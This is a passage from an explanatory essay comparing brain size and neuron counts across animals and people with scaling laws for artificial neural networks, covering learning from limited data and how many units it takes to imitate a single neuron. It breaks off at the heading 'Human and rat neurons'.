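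*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) combined 49 studies in which 672 animals from 33 species, including both birds and mammals, had to tell a larger quantity from a smaller one. The measure of precision was the Weber fraction, the proportional difference an animal needs to distinguish two quantities reliably. An animal with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can tell 10 items from 12, while one with 0.5 can tell 10 only from 15 or more. The density of neurons in the cortex (or its equivalent in birds) predicted precision better than any other brain measure, including brain volume.

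This supports the idea that neurons matter more than volume, but it doesn't show that the number of neurons is what matters, because densely packed neurons may help mainly by shortening connections. The comparison with number was also weak, because Bryer and colleagues had actual neuron counts for only 12 species. They calculated the number for other primates from brain mass, so for those species it could add little information beyond brain mass.

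Some abilities may not depend on brain size. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, tested 203 birds from 15 species, mostly songbirds. The birds had to pull, flip, pierce or drag obstacles to reach food, learn which of two colours marked a reward, relearn this after the colours switched, and reach around a transparent barrier. Species with larger brains needed fewer trials to remove the obstacles, but brain size had no significant relation to performance on the other tasks.

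With only 15 species, failing to find a relation is weak evidence that there is none. On the scale used in the analysis, the effect of absolute brain size was −0.59 for removing obstacles, −0.28 for relearning the colours and −0.11 for first learning them, where a negative number means that species with larger brains needed fewer trials. The uncertainty range for relearning includes both zero and an effect as large as the one for obstacles. But species that were good at removing obstacles weren't reliably good at the other tasks, which is hard to explain if a single general ability grows with the brain.

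*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* rejects Herculano-Houzel's argument that species with similar numbers of forebrain neurons should have similar abilities. It accepts that neurons matter but finds the correlation between neuron number and ability too noisy for such predictions, especially between distantly related animals. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further and disputes the idea that "cognitive" brain regions are general-purpose computers whose capacity biologists can measure by volume or neuron number.

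Ability may also stop increasing beyond some brain size. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that the processing capacity of a primate brain would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain. White matter grows faster than grey matter, so connections fill a larger share of a larger brain, rising from about a third of a human brain to, by Hofman's estimate, about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. The peak is a prediction from a model, as no primate has a brain that large. The power laws for neural networks have no such peak as long as the amount of data grows with the network.

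### Why more neurons should help

Even if larger brains do better, it isn't obvious why. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on neuron counts, Scott Alexander asks why someone with 150 billion neurons should do better than someone with 100 billion on an IQ test question that gives them a minute or less to complete a visual pattern. Extra neurons could store more facts, but the question requires almost no knowledge.

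A larger brain may store more patterns and so be more likely to have one similar to a new problem. Alexander doubts this, because a person who has practised on thousands of these puzzles has stored far more examples than a gifted beginner, yet the beginner may still do better. Proposing that a larger brain has a larger region for recognising patterns would still leave unexplained why a larger region recognises them better.

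Alexander's preferred explanation for what a larger brain gains is based on superposition, in which concepts share the same units and interfere with each other. If extra neurons worked like extra width in Liu and Gore's theory, 50% more of them would reduce this interference by a third. Alexander adds that solving a puzzle means searching through many possible answers before the brain's activity fades into noise. With less interference, the search could be more accurate and last longer.

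A friend whom Alexander quotes suggests a mathematical explanation. Adding together waves of different frequencies can approximate almost any curve, and more waves give a closer fit. Similarly, a network needs enough adjustable parts to represent the right rule for a problem. Extra parts also help because many different settings then give nearly the right answer, so the network is more likely to learn one of them. Blum and Rivest's result about tiny networks fits this explanation, since a slightly larger network made an intractable learning problem easy.

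These answers explain why size could help with reasoning as well as memory. But they come from artificial networks and don't show how much an extra billion neurons would raise a person's score.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

In large meta-analyses and recent brain-imaging samples, the correlation between people's brain volume and their test scores is about 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that brain volume accounts for, which is 4% to 16%. Part of the range comes from differences between the tests, because a short or unreliable test weakens the correlation.

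Suppose that brain volume has a standard deviation of 10% of its average. A brain 20% larger than average is then two standard deviations above it. With a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between brain volume and test scores, the expected score for a person with such a brain is 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations above average, or 6 to 12 IQ points. That is higher than the scores of 66% to 79% of people, though many people with brains of that size would still score below average.

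The correlation between brain size and test scores doesn't show that a larger brain causes higher scores. Good nutrition and health in childhood could increase both, as could many other differences between families. Comparing siblings removes some of these differences but not all. Genetic evidence suggests that part of the correlation is causal, but the genes that influence test scores also affect many other features of the brain and body.

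The correlation also doesn't show that neurons are responsible. Alexander points out that nobody seems to have checked whether people with higher scores have more neurons, because the standard way of counting them dissolves the brain. Animal studies give mixed results. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* cites an experiment in which guppies bred for larger brains also had more neurons. In its own data, larger fish had larger brains with more neurons in comparisons between cohorts raised in different conditions, but not within a cohort. Bryer and colleagues cite a study of mice in which neuron numbers in several brain regions didn't predict performance on a set of tasks.

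### Small differences in size, large differences in ability

Network scaling laws suggest that the differences in size between human brains should hardly matter. Suppose one brain is 20% larger than another and has 20% more synapses, and that a synapse counts as a parameter. In Liu and Gore's account, the part of the loss that comes from limited size falls as N^(−1/3), so it is multiplied by

1.2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.94.

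The part of the loss that comes from size falls by 6%. If limited experience originally contributed the same amount of loss and does not change, the total reducible loss falls by only 3%. Halving the part that comes from size would take eight times as many synapses. At the same density of synapses, a brain of 1,350 grams would have to grow to about 11 kilograms.

The effects are equally small on other measures. In the game-playing networks that Gros describes, the odds of winning are proportional to the number of parameters, so a network with 20% more parameters would get 54.5% of the points against the smaller one. That is a lead of 32 Elo points, while the ratings of human chess players differ by well over a thousand. By van Schaik and colleagues' line for primates, a primate with a 20% larger brain would choose the right cup 2 percentage points more often.

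People differ far more in ability than a scaling law would predict from the sizes of their brains. Healthy adult brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, yet a few people make discoveries in mathematics while others struggle with everyday arithmetic. These differences do not contradict the scaling law, which predicts only the effect of changing size. Developers can train the same design at several sizes and keep everything else fixed, but people also differ in their genes, health and experience. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 between brain volume and test scores leaves at least 84% of the variation in scores to causes other than volume. How those causes can have such large effects remains to be explained.

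Some of the apparent difference comes from the tests. IQ measures relative standing, and psychologists set the average to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. If people's abilities became more alike, psychologists could rescale the scores to be as spread out as before. Test designers also leave out questions that everyone or nobody can answer. Nearly everyone can recognise faces and hold a conversation, so these abilities contribute little to the spread of scores. No formula converts loss into IQ, so a 3% reduction in loss could correspond to 6 or 12 IQ points.

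This explanation works less well for what people achieve outside tests. Even compounded over a long task, a 3% advantage makes little difference. If one person gets each step right 99% of the time and another makes 3% fewer errors, their chances of completing 100 steps without a mistake are 36.6% and 37.7%. Alternatively, many valuable tasks may become solvable within a narrow range of loss close to the floor, so a tiny improvement would make a large number of them solvable at once. This assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty, which nobody has measured.

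Noise in brain development is a more promising explanation. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and each may make neurons a little less reliable or their connections a little less suitable. The sum of many small effects tends to follow a bell curve, as test scores roughly do. On this view, a brain of human size without such mutations would do better than any real one, and people fall short of it by different amounts. Because errors compound, noise would affect long chains of reasoning much more than quick perception. Raising the error rate from 0.5% to 1% per step would lower the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 61% to 37%. Noise would also explain why people with higher scores tend to react faster, since a noisier brain has to gather signals for longer before it can decide.

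The same idea explains why the effect of brain size is easier to see across species than within one. Individual differences largely cancel out in a species average, and brain size varies far more between species than within one. Van Schaik and colleagues' results fit this, because the relation between brain size and ability became clearer when each average included more animals. Averaging also removed measurement errors, though, so the improvement doesn't prove that differences in development had been obscuring the relation.

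Specialised circuits could explain differences in particular skills. Some people with savant syndrome can do long calculations in their heads or remember scenes in great detail, often despite difficulties with other tasks. Their brains needn't be larger if more of the available tissue serves one skill. But specialised circuits don't easily explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others too, a pattern psychologists summarise with a single factor, g, for general intelligence. If people differed mainly in specialised circuits, a score on one test would be a poor predictor of scores on the others. There may be a mixture, in which all tasks share memory and the ability to learn, and people build skills such as chess on top of these through practice.

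People might also have slightly different brain designs. A better design can matter much more than size, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed. But large differences in design should be visible in brain scans and would probably divide people into distinct groups, whereas scores vary smoothly. Differences in the fine pattern of connections are harder to rule out.

Finally, people may learn at different speeds. A child who enjoys numbers gets far more practice with them than one who doesn't, so genes that affect interests can also affect experience. Interests alone can't explain why the same people do well in unrelated subjects, but differences in how quickly synapses change could explain this. A poorly chosen learning rate can waste much of a network's training data, and a brain whose synapses adjust too slowly or too readily might likewise waste experience.

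If synapses that recover 10% faster have the same effect as 10% more neurons, they reduce the part of the loss that comes from size by only 3%, which is too little to explain large differences. Learning speed could explain them only if it varied much more than brain size does. If one person learned twice as much as another from the same experience, and the exponent of 1/3 for data applied to brains, the part of the loss that comes from limited experience would be 21% lower for the faster learner. That is more than three times the reduction that a 20% larger brain would make in the part that comes from size.

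## How much experience brains and networks learn from

A compute-optimal language model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. By age 30, a person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds and has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or one second per 100,000 synapses. If a second counts as a token and a synapse as a parameter, the model has had about two million times as much experience per connection as the person. But other ways of counting experience change the person's ratio of experience to synapses by a factor of tens of millions.

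### Ways of counting a person's experience

The words a person hears and reads are the part of human experience closest to a language model's training text. A child learning English encounters about 10 million words a year, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age. At these rates, a person has encountered 300 to 500 million words by age 30. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) counts a token as about 0.8 English words, which makes this roughly 500 million tokens.

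The other rows of the table rest on rough assumptions, explained below it.

| What counts as experience | Amount by age 30 | Per synapse | Compared with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 5 × 10⁸ tokens | 0.000005 | 1/4,000,000 |
| Seconds lived | 10⁹ seconds | 0.00001 | 1/2,000,000 |
| Sensory input without repetition | 10¹¹ tokens | 0.001 | 1/20,000 |
| Raw signal from one eye | 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens | 6 | 1/3 |
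| Seconds lived by a line of ancestors | 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 200 | 10 times |

The figure for the eye assumes a common rough estimate of 10 million bits a second, and 16 bits per token, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 65,536. At that rate, a person comes close to the compute-optimal ratio. But most of the signal is predictable from what came just before, as when someone sits looking at a screen. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, calls the raw bit rate meaningless for this reason, and says that images, video and sound usually reduce to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a person sees a new scene worth 1,000 tokens every ten seconds, the ratio falls to a thousandth of a token per synapse.

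Gwern also points out that blind or deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on the full bit rate of the eyes. But it doesn't show that people could do without sensory experience, since blind people still learn a great deal from touch and sound.

The last row treats evolution as earlier training. Nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, so a single line of ancestors has lived about 20 million times as long as a 30-year-old. But very little of that experience can reach a newborn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, while the synapses may store 59 terabytes or more. At 16 bits per token, the genome holds about 400 million tokens, roughly as many as the words a person meets by age 30. Evolution therefore can't have set each synapse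 individually. It may have supplied a good design and a good way of learning, which in AI would come from engineers rather than the training text.

The number of synapses is also uncertain. If there are 10¹⁵, every ratio in the table would be ten times lower. But only some synapses deal with language, so the number of words per relevant synapse is higher than the table shows. By every count except the raw signal and the ancestors' lifetimes, a person has thousands or millions of times less experience per connection than a compute-optimal model.

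### Would a larger brain need a longer childhood?

Gros takes the rule that training compute grows as N² and applies it to brains. If a standard human brain takes 15 years to train, a brain twice as large would need 2² = 4 times as much training, which Gros takes to mean 60 years. Gros adds that in machine learning, performance stays fairly flat for most of the training and rises quickly only towards the end. Someone with the larger brain would therefore be behind people with standard brains for the first 40 to 50 years, so doubling the brain may never have been a viable option for evolution. Gros offers this as a hypothesis and notes that other limits, such as the energy a brain uses, may have mattered more.

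Four times the compute doesn't mean four times the years, because a larger brain also computes faster. All its synapses work at the same time, so a brain with twice as many does about twice the work each second:

time = compute / speed = 4/2 = 2.

The same law therefore gives 30 years rather than 60. Splitting compute into parameters and experience gives the same answer, because if parameters double and compute quadruples, experience only doubles. The 60 years would be right for an artificial network twice as large trained on the same chips, because each token would take twice as long.

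The law is based on the number of parameters, so "twice as large" means twice as many synapses. If the density of synapses is constant, doubling the neurons in a primate's cortex gives 1.9 times as many synapses, and the law implies 28 years of experience. At the rodent rate of growth, doubling the neurons gives three times as many synapses, and the law implies 45 years.

The larger brain would need the 30 years to make the best use of its size, but it could catch up with the smaller brain much sooner. With Epoch AI's constants in the Chinchilla formula, a model twice as large as a compute-optimal one reaches the same loss with 57% as much text. By this estimate, the larger brain would need less than nine years to reach the level the smaller one reaches at 15.

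Gros's claim about a long lag doesn't fit language models either. Their loss falls fastest at the start of training, and it falls more per token in larger models than in smaller ones. A lag could still arise if the larger brain stayed highly changeable for 30 years, like a network partway through its learning-rate schedule.

Comparing species gives no clear support for the law. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the time to maturity were proportional to the number of neurons, and humans took 15 years, a mouse would mature in four and a half days. If it grew with the square of that number, as in Gros's calculation, a mouse would need about five minutes. Mice take about six weeks, so between these two species the time grows as roughly the 0.7 power of the number of neurons. A human brain is 3.2 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, but chimpanzees take more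 than ten years to mature, so the exponent there is less than 0.35. The time to maturity also depends on how long the body takes to grow, so neither exponent reflects only how much experience a brain needs.

A more basic reason to doubt that the law applies to brains is that it describes how to reach a given loss with the least compute. Evolution had no fixed budget of compute to divide between brain size and childhood. A larger brain needs more food every day and makes birth harder, while a longer childhood delays reproduction and raises the risk of dying first. The best balance between brain size and length of childhood therefore needn't resemble the best balance for a company that pays for chips.

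Human brains are also far from the compute-optimal ratio by most ways of counting. At one token per second, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 63 million years to reach 20 tokens per synapse. If 15 years is enough for a human brain, its training follows some other rule, and the law for language models can't predict how many more years a larger brain would need.

### Very large networks with little experience

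*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that a brain is a very large network trained on very little data, and that it learns from few examples because it is so large. Gwern suggests testing the idea with a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million words of carefully chosen, varied text. With 100 trillion parameters, the network would train on about one word per million parameters, an even lower ratio than a person's.

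Gwern suggests that such a network might learn general rules through an effect called grokking, although by ordinary reasoning it would only memorise its text. A small network trained on arithmetic may first memorise all the examples and fail on new ones. If training continues long enough, it sometimes finds a general rule and begins to get new examples right. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, makes this more likely, since small parameters leave less room for memorised detail. Gwern would also repeatedly raise the learning rate very high and lower it again, to push the network out of parameter settings where it has only memorised examples. A very large network might make this easier by having many smooth paths between settings.

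The proposal would explain why people remember little of what they read but apply it well to new problems, while language models memorise whole pages and make odd mistakes. Gwern also finds the usual explanations for human efficiency weak. For example, children do choose some of their experience, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

All this is speculation, as Gwern says. There is almost no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and grokking has been clearest in tiny networks on simple tasks. As a cheaper first test, Gwern suggests training small models on arithmetic with the proposed method and checking whether errors on the hardest 0.1% of problems fall with a better exponent.

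A stronger version of the view holds that, for very large networks, size multiplied by training time largely determines performance. A brain twice as large would then learn in seven and a half years what the smaller one learns in 15. The Chinchilla formula gives a similar result for one doubling, but the two predictions diverge with further doublings. Under the formula, even an infinitely large model needs 14% of the text that a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same loss, so size alone can reduce the text needed by at most a factor of seven. If size explains why people need thousands of times less text than language models, the formula must fail for networks that are very large relative to their data.

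If large brains need fewer examples, animals that have them should mature sooner, yet intelligent animals tend to grow up slowly. Gwern replies that this kind of learning takes many steps, one after another, so a larger brain can't do them all at once.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has drawn opposite lessons from comparing the number of connections in brains and networks. In a 2020 interview quoted by Slashdot, he said GPT-3 was about a thousand times smaller than the brain and called for a massive increase in scale. In a later interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said chatbots with about a trillion connections know far more than a person with 100 trillion, and suggested that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. Both lessons could be partly right, because storing a lot of knowledge per connection is different from learning a lot per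 example.

Part of the human advantage also disappears when the network has already been trained. A speaker at a panel hosted by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, argued that earlier comparisons were between an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network. On a new task with few examples, a large trained language model comes much closer to the student. The big difference is that the model needed far more text beforehand.

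### Large models on limited text

Since 2025, several groups have trained models that are large for the amount of text they get, partly because developers expect to run out of new text before they run out of compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, repeating the text helped at first, but too many repetitions made the loss rise again. Larger models helped little, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

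Tuning the weight decay changed the result. The best value for the two larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. The loss then fell steadily with size, and its distance from a limit of 3.43 shrank as N^(−1.02), where N is the number of parameters. Halving that distance takes about twice as many parameters, compared with eight times as many under the 1/3 exponent for ordinary training. The fit has three constants and only four model sizes, so both the exponent and the limit are uncertain.

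Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from ensembles. They trained several models separately on the same text, with different starting weights and different orders of examples, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss from combining ensembles, larger models and strong weight decay. A single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

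qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. The table compares these experiments with a compute-optimal model and a person.

| Learner | Different tokens | Parameters or synapses | Tokens per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 |
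| Largest single model of Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 0.14 |
| Ensemble in *NanoGPT Slowrun* | 100 million | 18 billion | 0.006 |
| Gwern's proposal, upper size | about 130 million | 100 trillion | 0.000001 |
| A person, words by age 30 | about 500 million | 100 trillion | 0.000005 |

These experiments support part of Gwern's view, since large networks can learn more from limited text if something stops them from memorising it. But they reduced the text needed by only five to ten times, which is far less than the difference between people and language models. Even the network with the least text for its size had about a thousand times as many words per parameter as a person has per synapse. The success of ensembles also suggests that one very large network may not be the best use of extra parameters.

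Without such strong weight decay, the best size is limited. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, with ten passes through the text. Larger models always fitted the training text better, but their scores on other tests levelled off or fell beyond a size that depended on the test. Grammar scores stopped improving at smaller sizes, while scores for knowledge about the properties of things kept rising with size, at least when models were trained on 50 million words or more.

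The two studies are consistent because the best size depends on the training method. Bryant and Liu likewise say that the constants in their formula with an overfitting term hold only for one training method, including how strongly that method discourages memorising. Extra neurons might therefore be useless or even harmful to a brain unless the way it learns changes too.

Gülbahar and colleagues also found a way to use more computation without adding many parameters. Their recursive model passes each token through the same block of weights repeatedly. Trained on about 10 million words, a model with 27.6 million parameters did best with 16 passes, reaching an average score of 46.2, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. With 32 passes it did slightly worse. The gain is small, but it shows that a network can get more from limited text by computing for longer as well as by being larger.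 Brains may do something similar, since signals can travel around the same circuits many times.

### Repeated text and mixture-of-experts models

A brain uses only a small share of its neurons at any moment, which makes it somewhat like a mixture-of-experts model. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated text affects such models by comparing dense and sparse models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. Each model processed about 20 tokens per active parameter in total, but some runs used only new text and others repeated a smaller amount many times.

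Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm. The sparse models began to be harmed at four repetitions. They did better than the dense ones when all the text was new, but worse at 32 repetitions. The harm depended on a model's total parameters rather than the number active for each token. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it harmed sparse models with 158 and 244 million in total, of which only 80 million were active.

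The router may be part of the reason. Between two checks early in training, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore sees much the same small share of the text repeatedly. But dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero during training, greatly reduced the damage from repetition without making the router more flexible. With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 repetitions, though no method worked as well as training on new text.

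Weight decay made no clear difference in these runs. But Jha and colleagues tried values only up to 0.4, and Kim and colleagues found that the best values were between 0.8 and 3.2. Jha and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which raising weight decay tenfold removed about 70% of the fitted overfitting effect at high repetition rates.

If the same pattern held for brains, idle synapses would still add to the risk of memorising, so sparse activity wouldn't by itself explain how people learn from little experience. Synapses that often fail to pass on a signal might act like dropout, but this is only an analogy.

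### Networks with a child's amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, tests how much a network can learn from as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training to under 10 million or under 100 million words. Many entrants use BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A network passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

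Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model they considered scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The models usually went through their text three to ten times, so their total training was larger than the word limits suggest.

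On this test, the difference between networks and children is small, but it looks much larger with ordinary training methods. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a model with 410 million parameters scored only 80.5% after training on about 300 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. The best BabyLM model did better with 100 million words, partly because it also learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Much of standard models' training data is therefore unnecessary for learning basic grammar, although it also teaches them facts that BLiMP doesn't test.

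People have a clearer advantage on harder grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a small model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of rare constructions that linguists often use to argue that children have inborn knowledge of grammar. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on five times as much text didn't help.

The choice of text can matter more than its amount. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters scored 78.9% on one kind of sentence after training on 100 million tokens with a small, targeted change to the data. Llama 3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. The researchers chose the change to help with this kind of sentence, which is one of many. Speech addressed to children has had no such consistent benefit. Bazin and colleagues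 found that models trained on 4.3 million words of children's conversations scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first BabyLM contest that networks can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, though not yet in the way people plausibly do. The contest doesn't test Gwern's proposal, because the models entered are many thousands of times smaller than a brain.

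## Whether artificial networks can be measured in neurons

The claim that a language model is thousands of times smaller than a brain depends on what in the model is counted as a neuron or a synapse. The simplest proposal is to match units with neurons, and another is to match parameters with synapses. Some neuroscientists reject both and match each neuron with a whole network of units, because a neuron does more than add up its inputs.

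### One model on the animal scale

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each of its units accounts for about 10,000 of them, a round figure close to GPT-3's width, it has 280 million units. Another way to convert parameters into neurons is to count each parameter as a synapse and divide by the number of synapses per neuron. A human brain with 86 billion neurons has about 1,160 synapses per neuron if it has 10¹⁴ synapses, and 11,600 if it has 10¹⁵. The last two rows of the table use the sizes of networks that researchers trained to imitate a single neuron.

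| What counts as one neuron | Neurons in Kimi K3 | Position among animals |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 280 million | Between a rat and a squirrel |
| 1,160 parameters, one per synapse | 2.4 billion | Between a squirrel and a macaque |
| 11,600 parameters, one per synapse | 240 million | Just above a rat |
| 8,000 parameters, a small network that imitates a neuron | 350 million | Between a rat and a squirrel |
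| 9.2 million parameters, a large network that imitates a neuron | 300,000 | A third of a honeybee |

The highest figure is 8,000 times the lowest. All the figures include parameters that are idle for a given token, because neuron counts for animals also include neurons silent at a given moment. Counting only the 104 billion active parameters would divide every figure by 27. The figure in the first row would then be 10 million neurons, far fewer than a mouse has.

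Three of the five rows give values close to those for the rat and the squirrel. This is partly a coincidence, because a unit in a large model and a neuron in the cortex both have about 10,000 inputs. That similarity doesn't show that a unit and a neuron do the same amount of work.

### How many neurons a brain has

The animal side of the scale is less exact than it looks. The figure of 86 billion neurons for a human comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked backwards from the published average, spread and range to the four separate counts, which are 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide:

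86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion.

Here 8.1 is the standard deviation in billions, and 3.18 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. Goriely found only one other study of whole human brains. It used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men.

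Brain size could explain part of the difference, since the men's brains weighed 1,509 grams on average and the women's 1,291. Scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion to brain weight would give 78.6 billion, well inside the men's interval. But the heavier brains in the second study didn't have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Age or small differences in laboratory procedure may also have contributed.

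The range from 61 to 99 billion is a factor of 1.6, which hardly matters next to the factor of 8,000 in the table. The choice of which neurons to count matters more. About 80% of them are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, tiny neurons with only about five incoming synapses each. By common rough figures, the whole cerebellum has less than 2 trillion synapses, while the 16 billion neurons of the cortex have between 16 and 160 trillion. The cerebellum therefore has about four-fifths of the human brain's neurons but at most about a tenth of its synapses, so even within the brain, a region's share depends on which of the two is counted.

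### What a single neuron computes

A unit in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs. A pyramidal neuron, the main kind of excitatory neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs on branching dendrites, and these inputs affect each other before they reach the cell body. Much of this happens through NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that let in more current when the dendrite around them is already active. Several inputs that arrive together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the whole tree. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the main difference between the two designs is that the cortex has complex structure inside each neuron, while a transformer has it only in the connections between simple units.

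The number of units needed to imitate a neuron depends on which part of its behaviour they must reproduce. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel in which two layers were enough to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. The first layer represented the dendrites and the second the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) set the harder target of predicting each spike to the millisecond.

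They began with a very simple model neuron, the kind used in spiking networks. A network with a single hidden unit predicted the model neuron's spikes almost perfectly. They then simulated a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, with its full dendritic tree and realistic receptors. They sent random spikes to its synapses and trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes from that input.

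Ordinary fully connected networks failed at this, but a convolutional network, which processes a stretch of recent input, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. Its AUC was 0.991, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it assigns a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time.

The 2021 journal version gives five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* gives a total of about 1,000 units for most of the successful networks, while ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' institute, gives 600 to 900. Most of the difficulty came from the simulated cell's NMDA receptors. Without them, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell.

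### Why 1,000 units is an upper limit

The experiment shows that a network of this size is enough to imitate the simulated cell, but a smaller one might also be enough. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers did nearly as well as seven, and puts the seven-layer network at 9.2 million parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) then matched the same simulated cell with a tiny fraction of that many parameters.

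Their network keeps a small set of memory values that fade at different rates, and uses a network with one hidden layer to update them every millisecond. About 20 memory values were enough. With about 53,000 parameters, this design reached Beniaguev and colleagues' accuracy threshold. A version that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite does, needed only about 8,000. The convolutional network needed so many more because it has no memory and must compute the cell's current state from a long stretch of past input every time.

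The simulated cell has 1,278 synaptic inputs, so the convolutional network uses about 7,200 parameters per synapse, and the smallest of the new networks uses about six. Most of the neuron's apparent complexity came from using an unsuitable network to imitate it. Six parameters per synapse is not far from the usual assumption of one, so these results are much stronger evidence against equating neurons with units than against equating synapses with parameters.

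This result applies to one simulated cell at one level of accuracy, and a living neuron may do more. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist quoted in Quanta Magazine, points out that the study compares one model with another, because nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs. Michael London, who co-wrote the study, adds that it isn't obvious how a network's number of layers relates to its complexity. The result therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as a unit.

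The experiment also has no counterpart in which neurons imitate a unit. A unit passes on a precise number, while a neuron sends spikes. If a neuron signalled a number by its firing rate and its spikes came at random times, a count of n spikes would give that number with a relative error of about 1/√n. Getting within 1% would take 10,000 spikes, or 1,000 neurons firing 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. This calculation is crude, since neurons may also use the timing of their spikes. But it shows that it can take many neurons to imitate a unit, as well as many units to imitate a neuron, because each system is built for a different kind of signal.

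Imitating a neuron is also different from doing its job. A rough description of a transistor's electrical behaviour takes three equations with 22 parameters, but a digital chip uses the transistor only as an on-off switch. Neurons may likewise have many properties that make their spikes hard to predict but contribute little to thinking. ELSC leaves open which of a neuron's computational abilities the brain uses. A network that replaced many neurons at once might not need 1,000 units per neuron, because it could leave out details that don't affect the group's output.

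Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind suggested to Quanta Magazine that if a neuron resembles a five-layer network, an image classifier with 50 layers might correspond to ten neurons. Ten is reasonable as an estimate of how many neurons a signal passes through in a row. But nothing known about small nervous systems suggests that a total of ten neurons could sort photographs into a thousand categories.

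Whether AI would benefit from more neuron-like units is a separate question. Idan Segev, another author of the 2020 study, would like developers to replace each unit with a small deep network. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, considers it an open question whether this would help. Spieler and colleagues provide some evidence that it could. A larger version of their artificial neuron scored over 70% on a difficult test with inputs 16,000 steps long, on which many transformers learned nothing. But the test favors the slowly fading memory built into their design, so the result is little evidence of how well it would do at tasks such as writing or programming.

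### Human and rat neurons

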